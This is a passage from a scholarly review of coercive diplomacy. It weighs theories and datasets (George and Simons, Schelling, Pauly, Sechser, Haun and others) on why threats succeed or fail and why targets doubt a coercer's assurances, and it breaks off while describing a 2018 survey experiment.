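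George and Simons found all four of the most significant conditions in the two successes, Laos and Cuba, and no more than one in any other case. This is weaker support than it looks, because part of the pattern follows from their definitions. They counted urgency only where there was an ultimatum, so North Vietnam, Libya and Nicaragua could never have had all four. And since the four appeared together in both successes, the comparison can't show which of them led to success.

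Several of the conditions are also beliefs held by the opponent. George concedes that he often had to reconstruct these afterwards, and that sometimes only the outcome reveals whether a condition was present, which doesn't help a president who has to decide beforehand. Relying on the outcome also brings George close to a mistake he warns against, which is to explain a failure by saying that the threat can't have been credible enough.

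In George's account, none of the eight conditions is sufficient, hardly any is necessary, and a strong one may make up for a weak one. They make a sensible checklist for a government considering a threat. But with only two clear successes, the study could not have shown that coercion always needs an assurance, even if it does.

### A recipe that requires assurance

In *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy*, Art and Cronin (2003) later extended the study to cases after the Cold War. They found a success rate of 32 percent, close to the 35 percent in Downes's review.

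Jakobsen's *Coercive Diplomacy* (2007) makes assurance a requirement of its "ideal policy" for coercing determined aggressors, states seeking weapons of mass destruction, and terrorists and their sponsors. The coercer must credibly threaten to defeat the opponent, or deny it what it wants, quickly and at little cost. It must also set a deadline, credibly assure the opponent that it will not face future demands, and offer something in return for compliance. Jakobsen holds that coercion is bound to fail without this policy, and may fail even with it if the opponent misjudges the situation or prefers defeat to giving in.

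Jakobsen sees a tension between these requirements much like Pauly's assurance dilemma. He also thinks leaders who expect to lose power or their lives will rarely comply unless they face certain defeat and get a very attractive offer, as Haiti's military rulers did in 1994, when the United States could offer them a comfortable exile.

Jakobsen counted 37 Western attempts between 1990 and 2005, of which five brought lasting success. Three of the five had every part of the ideal policy: Haiti in 1994, Bosnia in 1995 and Kosovo in 1999. The other two lacked at least one part. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 without facing a threat to defeat it quickly and easily, although Jakobsen considers the assurances it received crucial. In 1996 Iraq pulled its forces out of its Kurdish region after the United States fired 44 cruise missiles and widened a no-fly zone. He records no deadline,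 inducement or assurance in that case, but still counts it as a lasting success. By his coding, then, coercive diplomacy can succeed without every part of the ideal policy. Iraq may have inferred that the attacks would stop if it withdrew, but in that case it did not need a stated assurance.

His list of 21 attempts to stop or reverse aggression allows a rough comparison. Thirteen of them included an assurance, and eight of those thirteen won at least temporary compliance. Of the eight attempts without an assurance, only the 1996 strike on Iraq succeeded. The difference is large, but twelve of the thirteen attempts with an assurance also offered an inducement, and none of the eight without an assurance did, so it is not possible to separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the reward.

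The demands sometimes changed too. In early 1999, Western governments threatened to bomb Serbia unless it gave NATO access to the whole country and accepted a referendum on independence for Kosovo. Serbia refused. In June, after eleven weeks of NATO bombing, it accepted terms that contained neither demand and came with assurances and inducements.

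## Why do targets fear punishment after giving in, and what reassures them?

Theorists have tended to assume that a coercer stops punishing once the target gives in, because punishing hurts the coercer too. A coercer that punishes a target after the target has complied will also find the next one harder to persuade. Pauly argues that targets often fear such punishment anyway, and that they are sometimes right.

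In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) set out a game in which the coercer would gain by punishing a target that had complied. He gave only the numbers, so the labels below are an interpretation. The target chooses first, the coercer responds, and higher numbers are better.

| Target | Coercer | Coercer gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defies | Spares it | 2 | 5 |
| Defies | Punishes it | 1 | 1 |
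| Complies | Spares it | 4 | 4 |
| Complies | Punishes it | 5 | 0 |

If the coercer makes no commitment, the target defies because it knows the coercer would lose a point by punishing defiance and gain a point by punishing compliance. If the coercer binds itself only to punish defiance, the target still defies, because it would get 1 for defying and 0 for complying. If the coercer binds itself only not to punish compliance, the target again defies, because it would get 5 for defying and 4 for complying. The target complies only if the coercer makes both commitments, because it would then get 1 for defying and 4 for complying. In Schelling's example, a government hunting for spies also has to promise them immunity if it wants them to come forward, however relentless the hunt.

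If the coercer got 3 points instead of 5 for punishing a target that had complied, it would spare the target without any promise, and the threat alone would be enough to secure compliance. So the promise matters most when the coercer would gain from punishing a target that complied, or when someone else decides whether to punish.

### Coercers that would rather punish

Some coercers have already decided on war and negotiate only as cover. Japan kept its diplomats talking in Washington in 1941 after it had decided to fight. Talks help an attacker keep the advantage of surprise and let it blame the other side when the war begins. Pauly argues that a target has to allow for this possibility even when the coercer is sincere, because an army gathered to back up a demand looks much like one gathered to invade.

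Other coercers want to make an example of the target. In 1975 Cambodia seized an American merchant ship, the SS *Mayaguez*, and its crew of forty. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, called for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release. He wanted to show future hostage-takers that "it is we who define the hazards". Punishing Cambodia after the release might discourage people from taking hostages, but it would give anyone already holding Americans less reason to let them go.

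A coercer can also break its promise through carelessness. The argument that punishment is a burden to the coercer assumes that stopping takes no effort, but sometimes it does. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the last chapter of Pauly's book, gives the example of WannaCry, a computer virus that hackers linked to North Korea released in May 2017. The virus scrambled the files on 230,000 computers, and the hackers demanded $300 to $600 to restore them. They made little effort to restore any files, and a week later only about 300 victims had paid. Distrust may not be the only reason so few paid, since some victims may have had copies of their files or refused on principle. But one victim in Shanghai gave distrust as the reason for not paying, and the mayor of Baltimore gave it as part of the reason after a different attack in 2019.

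Pauly finds a similar pattern at the International Criminal Court, which can indict commanders but has no police to arrest them. According to research by Andrew Miller, armed groups attack civilians less after the court indicts people connected with them, but attacks return to their old level if the court doesn't lift the indictments. Pauly thinks the groups first hoped to get the indictments lifted and then gave up. The same pattern could also arise if they were afraid at first and then noticed that nobody was coming to arrest them.

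### Several demands, one punishment

A target may comply with one demand and still suffer because of another. In August 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in South Korean banks if Iran released five American detainees. Iran released them in September, and the money went to Qatar, which was to oversee its payment. Before Iran had received any of it, Hamas, a Palestinian armed group that Iran supports, attacked southern Israel. The United States then pressed Qatar to freeze the money again.

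Iran had done what the agreement required, but its relief still depended on a dispute that the agreement didn't cover. The deal was closer to a trade than to a threat, and the Americans probably hadn't planned to go back on it. But the next time the United States offers Iran relief on one issue, Iran has reason to ask how disputes over other issues might affect that relief.

Pauly calls demands entangled when the coercer uses the same punishment for all of them. Schelling's child made a similar point by saying that Daddy was already mad. Demands are often entangled because governments mostly coerce rivals, with whom they usually have several disputes at once. Interest groups at home may also object if the government offers relief before winning the concession they care about.

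Pauly's remedy is to attach a separate punishment to each demand. The earlier rule, that a target complies when (*p* − *q*)*H* is greater than *v*, shows why this could help. Suppose a coercer makes two demands and threatens a single harm of 100. The target puts the chance of punishment at 0.9 if it refuses either demand and 0.2 if it grants both, so granting both reduces its expected harm by 70. But it would lose 20 by granting the first demand and 60 by granting the second. The total of 80 is more than 70, so it refuses both. Granting only the first would not help, because the chance of punishment would still be 0.9.

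Now suppose the coercer threatens a harm of 50 for each demand, with the same chances of punishment as before. Each concession reduces the target's expected harm by 35, so the target grants the first demand and refuses the second. Splitting the punishment has gained the coercer one concession.

Splitting the threat evenly can also lose the coercer a concession that a single threat would have won. If the target lost only 45 by granting the second demand, it would have granted both under the single threat, since 65 is less than 70. With a harm of 50 behind each demand, the target grants only the first. A coercer that put 30 behind the first demand and 70 behind the second would get both, but it would have to know roughly how much the target loses by granting each.

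Pauly also thinks that separating demands is a sign of sincerity. The coercer has to decide which demands matter most and defend that choice at home, and a government looking for an excuse to attack is less likely to do this. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives a related reason to believe a state that ranks its demands. A state that wants concessions gets more on the issues it cares about by being honest about its priorities.

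Sometimes a coercer separates its demands by dropping the largest one, such as a change of government. Pauly accepts that this may work simply because the coercer is asking for less, in which case the success isn't evidence that assurance works.

### Allies and legislatures

A coercer can make a threat more severe by recruiting allies, but the allies may then punish the target on their own initiative. In 1757 the French general Montcalm accepted the surrender of Fort William Henry, a British post in North America, and agreed to let the garrison leave. France's Native allies, who had come for plunder and felt the agreement cheated them of it, attacked the British columns as they left and caused dozens of casualties.

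The danger to a deal comes from a spoiler, an actor that wants more than the coercer does and has its own means of punishing the target. An ally that wants less than the coercer doesn't endanger the deal, because any terms that satisfy the coercer will satisfy it too.

Spoilers can also come from within the coercer's own government. In 2017 the American Congress restricted the president's power to lift the sanctions imposed on Russia for interfering in the 2016 election. Such a law makes it harder for a president to let Russia off lightly, but also harder to promise it relief. An approaching election can also cast doubt on a promise of relief, since the next government may not honour the deal.

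The coercer can try to win spoilers over, compensate them, or keep them out of the talks, and it helps if the target can see this happening. Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis both observed that governments often communicate best with an adversary by letting it overhear what they tell someone else. A target learns more from seeing a coercer argue with its own hard-liners than from a private assurance, because a coercer that secretly wanted war would have little reason to restrain allies who wanted it too.

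Secret talks can keep spoilers from interfering until the deal is done, and Pauly argues that a deal is easier to block than to undo. But a legislature that had no part in the deal may feel free to reverse it.

### What a concession gives away

Even a coercer that means to keep its promise may change its mind because of what it learns from the concession. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes Iraq's position under international sanctions between 1991 and 2003 over its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. Revealing more about the programmes made sanctions relief unlikely, but so did continued denial. The leadership also had trouble controlling the officials who were supposed to carry out its decisions.

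Pauly extends the idea to coercion in general. A government that demands a full confession doesn't know how it will react to one, because it doesn't yet know what it will learn. Even if its promise not to punish is sincere, it may decide that the target is more dangerous than it thought or too dishonest to deal with, and an ally that had been willing to settle may try to block a deal.

The remedy is to show the target what the coercer already knows. Pauly compares this with an interrogation, where a careful suspect admits only what the police can already prove. If the police lay out their evidence, the suspect can confess to that much without making things worse. But the suspect also learns what the police have missed, so the method works well if the coercer mainly wants some activity to stop, and less well if it needs the whole truth.

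Pauly's doctoral dissertation, *Stop or I'll Shoot, Comply and I Won't* (2019), also suggested separating demands and controlling coalitions, but its third remedy was to make concessions less visible, so that a target could deny having given in. In terms of the rule, being able to deny a concession makes it less humiliating and so lowers *v*, which is what a target that fears looking weak needs. Sharing knowledge instead lowers *q*, the chance of punishment after compliance, and is needed when a target fears incriminating itself.

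A concession can also invite more demands, because it shows that the target is willing to concede. Pauly, drawing on Dale Copeland's work, sees this in the American talks with Japan in 1941. On 28 August the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburō Nomura, offered substantial concessions. Roosevelt answered on 3 September by adding two conditions. Nomura conceded more the next day, but the Americans refused his offer and ended the talks. They reopened talks in November, and Nomura was again ready to comply when the Americans added ten more demands. In Pauly's account, Japan's leaders concluded that the oil embargo would continue whatever they did.

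This makes assurance a more plausible factor than George and Simons's account suggests, but it doesn't replace their explanation. Each new condition also made the demand larger, so the record is consistent with either explanation: Japan doubted it would ever get relief, or it found the demand too great. Pauly himself says that no theory of coercion can fully explain Japan's decision.

### Hostages, secrets and small steps

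Courts solve much of this problem in ordinary business. Schelling notes that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits, because few people would lend to a borrower they couldn't sue. Such a promise needs an authority that can punish a breach and a way to detect one. Governments and criminals often have neither, so Schelling looked for substitutes.

One of Schelling's examples is a kidnapper who would like to let a prisoner go but expects the prisoner to talk to the police. Both would be better off if the prisoner could make a believable promise to keep quiet. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to an act that the kidnapper could use for blackmail or, if there is nothing to confess, commit one in front of the kidnapper. The coercer is willing to keep its promise but can't safely do so until the target has bound itself.

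He also imagines one gunman with six bullets robbing twenty men. They can make him surrender by threatening to rush him, as long as they can also promise not to kill him afterwards. If he can show that he would never believe the promise, the threat fails and he keeps the upper hand. The men may also have to let him escape, and a promise of immunity would do little to reassure him if they could identify him to the police later. They might then have to let him take one of them hostage, so that the other nineteen would keep quiet for that man's sake.

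Hostages like those the British demanded from the Arab tribes let a coercer stop the punishment early and still have a hold on the target. Schelling notes in *The Art of Commitment* that this is especially useful in an intense crisis, when there is no time to wait for full compliance. But such hostages don't protect the target if the coercer breaks its own promise. For that, the coercer has to hand over something it values.

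A coercer that offers a hostage as a guarantee also has to convince the target that it values the hostage. A king may send his daughter to live at an enemy's court, but the enemy can't be sure that he is fond of her. Schelling proposed, not very seriously, that every American five-year-old should attend kindergarten in the Soviet Union, which would make an American surprise attack almost unthinkable. He doubted that a matching Soviet programme would convince the Americans, because they couldn't be sure how much the Soviet government cared about its children. He added that two countries could achieve a similar effect without moving anyone, by leaving their populations undefended against each other's weapons.

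Two sides can divide an exchange into small steps without needing a hostage. Schelling supposes that two people each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks the whole sum. If they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment, and each has a reason to continue because cheating would end the arrangement. A coercer could similarly lift some sanctions after each part of the concession.

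This only works if the concession can be divided. A government can give up its missiles a few at a time, but the foothold across a river in Fearon's model changes hands all at once. The two donors also stay equally strong, whereas the government gets weaker with each step. By the last few steps, it has little left to bargain with if the coercer breaks the deal. The coercer could provide most of the relief early, but then it would have less to withhold if the target stopped.

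### Does a stronger threat weaken the promise?

Massing troops on a border can make a coercer's threat more believable but weaken its promise to spare a target that complies. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly treats this assurance dilemma as a general rule and describes two ways it can arise. It can arise gradually as the coercer grows stronger, because the coercer then has more power to punish and less to hold it back after the target has complied. It can also arise suddenly, when the coercer lets someone else, such as an ally or a legislature, decide whether to punish. Conversely, a coercer could prove that it won't use a weapon by locking it away, but that would also remove the threat.

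This describes many real crises convincingly, but it isn't true of every step that strengthens a threat. Schelling treats a threat and a promise as parts of one conditional commitment, in which the coercer binds itself to punish a target that defies it and spare one that complies. In principle, a coercer can strengthen both parts together. The dilemma arises because the usual ways of showing resolve, such as massing an army or recruiting an angry ally, aren't conditional on what the target does.

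Clear terms can strengthen both the threat and the promise. Schelling argues that a loophole weakens a threat because the target expects the coercer to use it to avoid carrying out a punishment that would also hurt the coercer. Clear terms also tell the target what will keep it safe. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he adds that the victim may need to know what the coercer does not want as well as what it does. He gives a 1950 example of vague terms. The agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, said it would give more money to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It hadn't first decided how much each country would otherwise get, so no government could tell afterwards whether it had gained or lost, and neither the reward nor the penalty was believable.

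A coercer can also divide its punishment into small parts. Schelling suggests that a recipient won't believe a donor who threatens to end all aid over a minor misuse of funds, but will believe one who cuts a little each time. The first few cuts show that the threat is real. If they stop when the misuse stops, the recipient also learns, before much is at stake, that the promise is real.

Pauly's three remedies also count against a strict trade-off between credible threats and credible assurances. A coercer that shows the target its evidence, or restrains an ally who wants war, makes its promise more believable and may weaken its threat only a little. In his dissertation, Pauly was more cautious on this point than in his later work, writing that changes in the credibility of threats and of assurances "do not always correlate". This fits these examples better than a strict trade-off does.

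Pauly calls deterrence and reassurance complementary in *Deterrence, Reassurance and the North Korean Nuclear Standoff* (2025). This is consistent with the dilemma, since a coercer can need both even though they are hard to achieve together.

The end of the Cuban missile crisis is a good test, because Robert Kennedy delivered an ultimatum and a pledge not to invade Cuba in the same conversation. Pauly thinks the pledge mattered more than the secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found in Russian archives that Khrushchev was preparing to ask his colleagues to accept Kennedy's offer without the concession on Turkey. Pauly admits most scholars don't share his view. Even if he is right, the archives don't show that the pledge would have worked without the ultimatum. They suggest that Khrushchev could take the threat of an attack more seriously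 while still believing the pledge.

Yoder calls the impression a coercer has to give "intermediate compatibility". The target should think the coercer is hostile enough to punish defiance, but not so hostile that it would punish compliance too. Yoder also argues that states generally find it harder to prove good intentions than to prove resolve. A state that is really willing to fight can often show it without giving up much, but one with peaceful intentions may have to make itself vulnerable to prove them. Friendly behaviour is also hard to interpret, because the other side may not know which issue it concerns, and a state that is gaining power may be friendly only until it is strong enough to act otherwise.

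Yoder's argument is mainly about states trying to show that their broad aims are compatible. A coercer has less to prove, since the target only has to believe that this particular punishment will stop, and can still see the coercer as an enemy. But Yoder holds that the same incentives lie behind both kinds of assurance. If so, a coercer worried about being ignored will usually find it easier to strengthen its threat than its promise, even when the target already believes the threat.

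## Why do threats by strong states so often fail?

Most compellent threats come from states that spend more on arms than their targets do, and most of those threats fail. The best evidence that stronger states don't do better at coercion comes from Sechser's dataset of 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001. If coercion worked mainly through fear, stronger states should do better, because they can threaten worse harm at less risk to themselves.

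Sechser found these threats by searching the two standard databases of international crises and disputes, earlier collections of cases, and histories of conflict. Each case had to include an explicit demand and a threat of force, made either in words or by moving troops. Several demands backed by one threat count as one case, so a long list of Japanese demands on China in 1936 is a single case. The quarrels over German reparations after the First World War count as several because Britain and France made a new threat each time.

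Sechser kept threats in his dataset that leaders may never have meant, including those that served as cover for a war they had already chosen. Insincerity is often obvious only afterwards, so removing such cases would mean using knowledge that the target didn't have.

A threat counts as a success if the target complied with the main substance of the demand, which happened in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41.4 percent. Partial compliance counts as failure. So does a case in which the coercer took what it had demanded by force, as when an American-led army drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Studies by Paul Huth and Vesna Danilovic found that threats to deter attacks on other countries succeeded 59 and 50 percent of the time, respectively. Sechser treats the comparison as tentative because states make deterrent and compellent threats in different circumstances.

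### Stronger coercers, fewer successes

Sechser compared the success rates of different kinds of coercer and threat.

| Threats | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Coercer outspent the target on arms | 163 | 36.2% |
| Coercer did not | 47 | 59.6% |
| Nuclear-armed coercer, non-nuclear target | 33 | 18.2% |
| All other pairs | 177 | 45.8% |
| With a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Without one | 48 | 12.5% |
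| Democratic coercer | 65 | 40.0% |
| Other coercer | 145 | 42.1% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the first three differences, but it could easily account for the small gap between democracies and other states.

The nuclear figures are less informative than they look. Only six threats by a nuclear-armed state against a non-nuclear one succeeded, and only one of those, a Soviet threat against France during the Suez crisis of 1956, could plausibly have invoked nuclear weapons. The comparison group also includes every threat made before 1945, when no state had nuclear weapons, so the comparison is partly between two eras. Those earlier threats include the ones from the late 1930s, the busiest period in the dataset, when Germany and Japan made repeated demands. Using different data, Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that states with a nuclear advantage tend to win their crises.

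Threats that came with a show of force succeeded four times as often as those without one. This bears on the assurance dilemma, in which massing troops makes a threat more believable but the promise not to punish those who comply less so. If the damage to the promise were usually the larger effect, shows of force should go with failure. Part of the difference may be that coercers who were bluffing didn't bother to mobilise, so the 48 threats without a show of force could include many empty ones.

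Scholars disagree about why shows of force help threats succeed, if they do. Post and Sechser set out two explanations in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*. Visible military action may make it politically damaging for a leader to back down, or it may simply put the coercer in a better position to fight.

### Choosing whom to threaten

Each of these comparisons covers only one feature of a threat. Strong coercers may demand more than weak ones or have disputes over different issues, and either could lower their success rate even if strength itself did not. A state's total arms spending is also only a rough guide to the force it can bring to a particular border or island. Sechser presents the figures as a first look and says they can't replace an analysis of several factors at once.

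States also choose when to make threats, which makes their success rates hard to compare. Suppose a weak state and a strong one each have ten disputes, and for each state, the target would give in to a threat in five of the ten. The weak state can't risk a war, so it makes a threat only when it is fairly sure the target will give in. It makes five threats, and four succeed. The strong state can risk being wrong, so it makes a threat in all ten disputes, and five succeed. The strong state has won more concessions, but its success rate is 50 percent and the weak state's is 80 percent.

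Some targets may also give way to a powerful neighbour before it has to threaten them, which would keep the easiest successes out of the data. Fearon showed that this kind of selection can mislead research on deterrence. An alliance should discourage attacks on the ally, but a challenger that goes ahead despite the alliance is likely to be unusually determined. So alliances can be associated with failed deterrence among the disputes that become crises, even if they prevent many other disputes from starting.

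Selection could therefore produce much of the gap between strong and weak coercers, but it doesn't explain why a target would fight a state likely to defeat it.

### Fighting to look tough

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that targets resist threats from strong states because they want to protect their reputations. A target that complies gives up what the coercer demands and also shows that it can be pushed, which may invite another demand.

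The threat can still succeed if the coercer understands the target's position. It can ask for less, or add a payment to make up for the damage, and then even a target that cares about its reputation will accept. Sechser argues that military strength makes it harder for a coercer to judge how much a concession would damage the target's reputation, so strong coercers are more likely to offer too little compensation and be refused.

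Sechser's later model in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* lets us illustrate the argument with invented numbers. Suppose a coercer wants land worth 100 and would have a 60 percent chance of winning all of it in a war. Fighting would do 15 worth of harm to a tough target and 30 to a timid one, and the coercer doesn't know which it faces. The timid target could expect 40 minus 30, or 10, from a war, so it would give up as much as 90 to avoid one. The tough target could expect 25, so it would give up no more than 75.

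Suppose there is an even chance of a second dispute just like the first. If the timid target gives up 90 today, the coercer learns that it is timid and will demand 90 again. If it fights today, the coercer will think it is tough and demand only 75 next time. Looking tough would save the target 15 in the second dispute, which is worth 7.5 today because that dispute has only an even chance of happening. The timid target will therefore refuse any first demand above 82.5.

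A coercer that sees this will ask for 82.5, and the timid target will agree. If the coercer overlooks it and asks for 90, it will end up at war with a target that would have settled. *Goliath's Curse* argues that strength makes this mistake more likely. For example, a powerful state that intends to stop after one demand may not realise that the target expects another.

A believable promise to make no further demands would also have solved the problem, and the coercer could then have obtained the full 90. This supports the part of Schelling's argument about further demands. The model does not cover Pauly's main concern, a coercer that carries out the original punishment after the target has complied.

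Sechser illustrates *Goliath's Curse* with Finland's refusal of Soviet demands in 1939. In the newspaper article *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*, Sechser (2022) compared the Finnish case with Ukraine, which Russia invaded after its threats there had failed.

### Coercers that can afford to gamble

Strong states could also fail more often without misjudging anything. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, the coercer chooses between a safe demand, which even a tough target will accept, and a larger one that only a timid target will accept. The table compares the coercer from the last example with a weaker one. Each coercer faces a single dispute, with a 30 percent chance that the target is tough.

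| | Weaker coercer | Stronger coercer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war | 50% | 60% |
| Cost of war to the coercer | 20 | 10 |
| Cost of war to a tough target | 10 | 15 |
| Cost of war to a timid target | 20 | 30 |
| Safe demand | 60 | 75 |
| Risky demand | 70 | 90 |
| Average gain from the risky demand | 58 | 78 |
| Better choice | Safe | Risky |
| Chance of refusal | 0% | 30% |

The weaker coercer does better to take a certain 60 than to gamble for 70, because a refusal would mean a damaging war. The stronger coercer would lose less in a war and gain more from the larger demand, so it does better to gamble. Its threats fail 30 percent of the time, while the weaker coercer's never fail, but it gains 78 on average, compared with 60 for the weaker coercer.

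The general rule compares three costs. Let *k* be the cost of war to the coercer, *t* the cost to a tough target and *s* the cost to a timid one. The coercer should gamble when the chance that the target is tough is below

(*s* − *t*) / (*s* + *k*).

This limit is 0.25 for the weaker coercer in the table and 0.375 for the stronger one. Greater power lowers *k* and raises both *s* and *t*. Sechser assumes that the ratio of *s* to *t* stays the same, so the gap between them widens. The lower *k* and the wider gap both raise the limit, so the coercer gambles more often.

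The same limit applies when a second dispute is possible. A timid target becomes harder to coerce, but a coercer that understands this lowers its first demand just enough to compensate, so the threat fails no more often than before. In this model, fear of further demands changes how much a coercer can get, but it leads to war only through a misjudgement like the one in *Goliath's Curse*.

The model also predicts that threats will succeed more often against targets with a reputation for toughness, because coercers ask less of them. A successful threat may therefore reflect the coercer's caution more than the target's weakness. Sechser acknowledges that the model is simplified, since the target can't make a counteroffer, there are no allies or other outsiders, and the winner of a war takes everything. The most important result here, that strong states make riskier demands, doesn't seem to depend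 on those simplifications.

### Who worries about the next demand?

If targets resist to discourage further demands, they should resist less when the coercer cannot make any. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, tested this on more than 200 threats and found that coercers less able to make new challenges succeeded more often.

Cebul and colleagues report that, by Sechser's measures, targets were more likely to resist a coercer that was close by, had attacked them before, or could send its forces far from home. Each of these traits should make a threat more believable, and so make targets more willing to comply. Their greater resistance is fairly good evidence that something else about these coercers worried them.

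It is less clear what that something was. Sechser accepts that the data can't directly prove that weak assurances were responsible. A target may hate a state that has attacked it before, or fear that giving in to that state would bring down its own government. Neighbours may also ask for things that are harder to give up, such as land.

Cebul and colleagues agree that fear of the future lies behind many refusals, but they doubt that targets are trying to build a reputation. In their view, a target refuses because it thinks the coercer will keep making intolerable demands whatever the target does, so giving in would gain it nothing. They differ from Sechser over whether the target thinks it can change the coercer's later behaviour. In Sechser's account, the target accepts the harm of resisting because it expects smaller demands next time.

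Cebul and colleagues allow that reputation may matter more in some disputes than in others. A target has more reason to resist when later disputes are likely to resemble the present one than when they are likely to be about something quite different, because a concession reveals a lot about how it will behave in similar disputes.

### Cheap threats

In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that American threats have become less convincing because the United States can now use force with so little sacrifice. It has replaced conscripts with volunteers, hired contractors, come to rely on precision bombing and drones, and paid for wars by borrowing. Even a half-hearted government would make a threat that took little sacrifice to make or carry out, so the target cannot judge from it how far Washington will go.

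Chamberlain counted 19 American compellent threats and found that 55 percent succeeded during the Cold War, against 25 percent afterwards. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, disputes three of the Cold War successes:

- In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly threatened China with nuclear weapons to end the Korean War. There is no evidence that the message ever reached China.
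- In 1970, the United States sent warships to the Mediterranean while Syrian tanks were invading Jordan. The aim was to deter the Soviet Union, and the tanks stopped because of breakdowns and Jordanian resistance.
- In 1972, American bombers attacked Hanoi and Haiphong to make North Vietnam accept a ceasefire. It signed an agreement almost identical to one it had accepted three months earlier.

Without those three cases, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 percent, and the difference between the two periods almost disappears. Sechser has a rival theory to defend and admits that they are ambiguous. But even on Chamberlain's count, 19 cases are too few to rule out chance.

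Sechser also questions the reasoning. If using force required little sacrifice from the United States, an opponent would have little reason to doubt that it would do so. Chamberlain answers that opponents expect a few bombs but doubt that the Americans will persist. Sechser replies that they doubt this because a long ground war still requires great sacrifice. Before the bombing of Libya in 2011, for instance, President Obama announced that he would not send ground troops. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, easily saw from this that American resolve had limits.

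Another explanation, from *Contra Schelling*, is that dominant states now find coercion harder because the power to act is more widely spread and countries depend on each other in more ways. This may well be true of recent decades, but the gap between strong and weak coercers appears in data that begin in 1918, and the United States made only about a tenth of the threats. Changes in recent American warfare or in today's world order can therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

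### Excessive demands

In *On Death Ground*, Phil Haun (2010) studied 116 disputes between 1918 and 2003 in which a great power could have invaded and occupied a weaker state that could not do the same to it. He argues that a great power is strong enough to make large demands, such as a change of government or the surrender of some of the weaker state's territory. These demands can threaten the survival of the state, its regime or its leader, and a target that thinks its survival is at stake will usually resist for as long as it can.

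Haun also explains why a great power would make a demand that is likely to fail. Sometimes it misjudges the target, and sometimes it wants a refusal, because an invasion is easier to defend at home and abroad if the other side has first turned down an ultimatum. Haun thinks this was part of the American approach to Iraq in late 1990. Threats meant to be refused lower the success rate of strong states, although they may do what the coercer wanted.

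Coercion succeeded in just over half of Haun's cases, compared with 36.2 percent for the stronger coercers in Sechser's data. The gap may come partly from definitions. Haun counts campaigns of limited force as coercion and measures strength by the ability to invade, whereas Sechser counts only explicit threats and measures strength by spending. The failures of strong states look less puzzling in Haun's data, but coercion still failed almost half the time against opponents who couldn't win.

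Haun uses the successes to argue against explanations based on broken promises. If weak states could never trust strong ones, most of them would not have given in. Haun says great powers largely overcame the commitment problem by acting in coalitions, bringing other great powers into the talks, exchanging concessions in small steps, and making it less embarrassing for the target's leaders to give in. But several of these measures are ways of giving assurance. Their success suggests that strong states can often make their promises believable, but gives no reason to think those states could do without such promises.

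Demands for a change of leadership can't account for most of the failures in Sechser's dataset. Only 23 of the 210 cases included one, while coercers that outspent their targets failed 104 times. Demands for territory were far more common, at 123 cases, but many involved disputed land whose loss would not have endangered the state. Haun's theory can also explain some of these cases, because it allows for a leader who fears that any concession will look weak and lead to a revolt. But extending it that far makes it harder to test, since almost any refusal could come from such a fear.

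### Power and distrust

Cebul and colleagues argue that a coercer's power makes its threat more credible but weakens its promise not to punish a target that complies. A state that would probably win a war is more likely to carry out its threat, but for the same reason it is more willing to threaten war again after the target has complied. Their theory does not specify which effect is larger, so greater power could make a target either more or less willing to give in.

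Several American cases support the argument that targets resist threats when they fear being punished even if they comply. In October 1950, American troops crossed into North Korea. The political scientist Thomas Christensen argues that this convinced Mao that war with the United States was inevitable, so he dismissed the American promises of restraint that followed. In 2002 and 2003, the Bush administration would not promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up his forbidden weapons. Iraq's government had worried about this for years, and its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, had complained to weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against attack whether or not it cooperated. These cases show that targets can have such fears, but not that the fears decided the outcome, since Mao and Saddam had other reasons to resist.

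The proposed remedy is a reputation for restraint, meaning a record of leaving targets alone after they comply. Such a record suggests that the coercer has limited aims. It can also give the coercer a reason to keep its word if it expects to need that reputation again, because breaking one promise would make the next harder to believe. A reputation for restraint differs from one for honesty, since a state that often bluffs can still keep every agreement it makes.

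Cebul and colleagues offer the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck as an example. After defeating Austria in 1866, he took none of its territory, and he later signed a series of treaties to convince other powers that Germany wanted nothing more. For some decades this helped prevent an alliance between France and Russia. But the example is mixed, because Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871, and Bismarck's successors soon undid much of his work. Even a reputation built over years may not reassure a target about the next leader.

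In 2013, the political scientist Max Abrahms described a related problem he called the credibility paradox. He argued that the violence that makes a terrorist group's threats believable also makes governments doubt its promises. People tend to infer a group's goals from its methods, so a group that kills civilians seems to want to destroy the society it attacks, even if its actual demand is limited. Governments then see little point in conceding.

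Cebul and colleagues object that in this account every step that strengthens a threat must weaken the promise. They also think the problem can arise without any error of judgement, because a strong coercer has more to gain from making further demands. The difference affects what a coercer can do about the problem, because it can't easily become less powerful but can avoid forms of violence that make its aims look unlimited.

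### An invented dispute with China

Cebul and colleagues tested their theory with a survey experiment in March 2018. They asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to imagine advising the president in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu Islands. If Washington refused, China would harass American patrols to push them out of nearby waters. China's president added that he looked forward to peaceful relations once the dispute was over.

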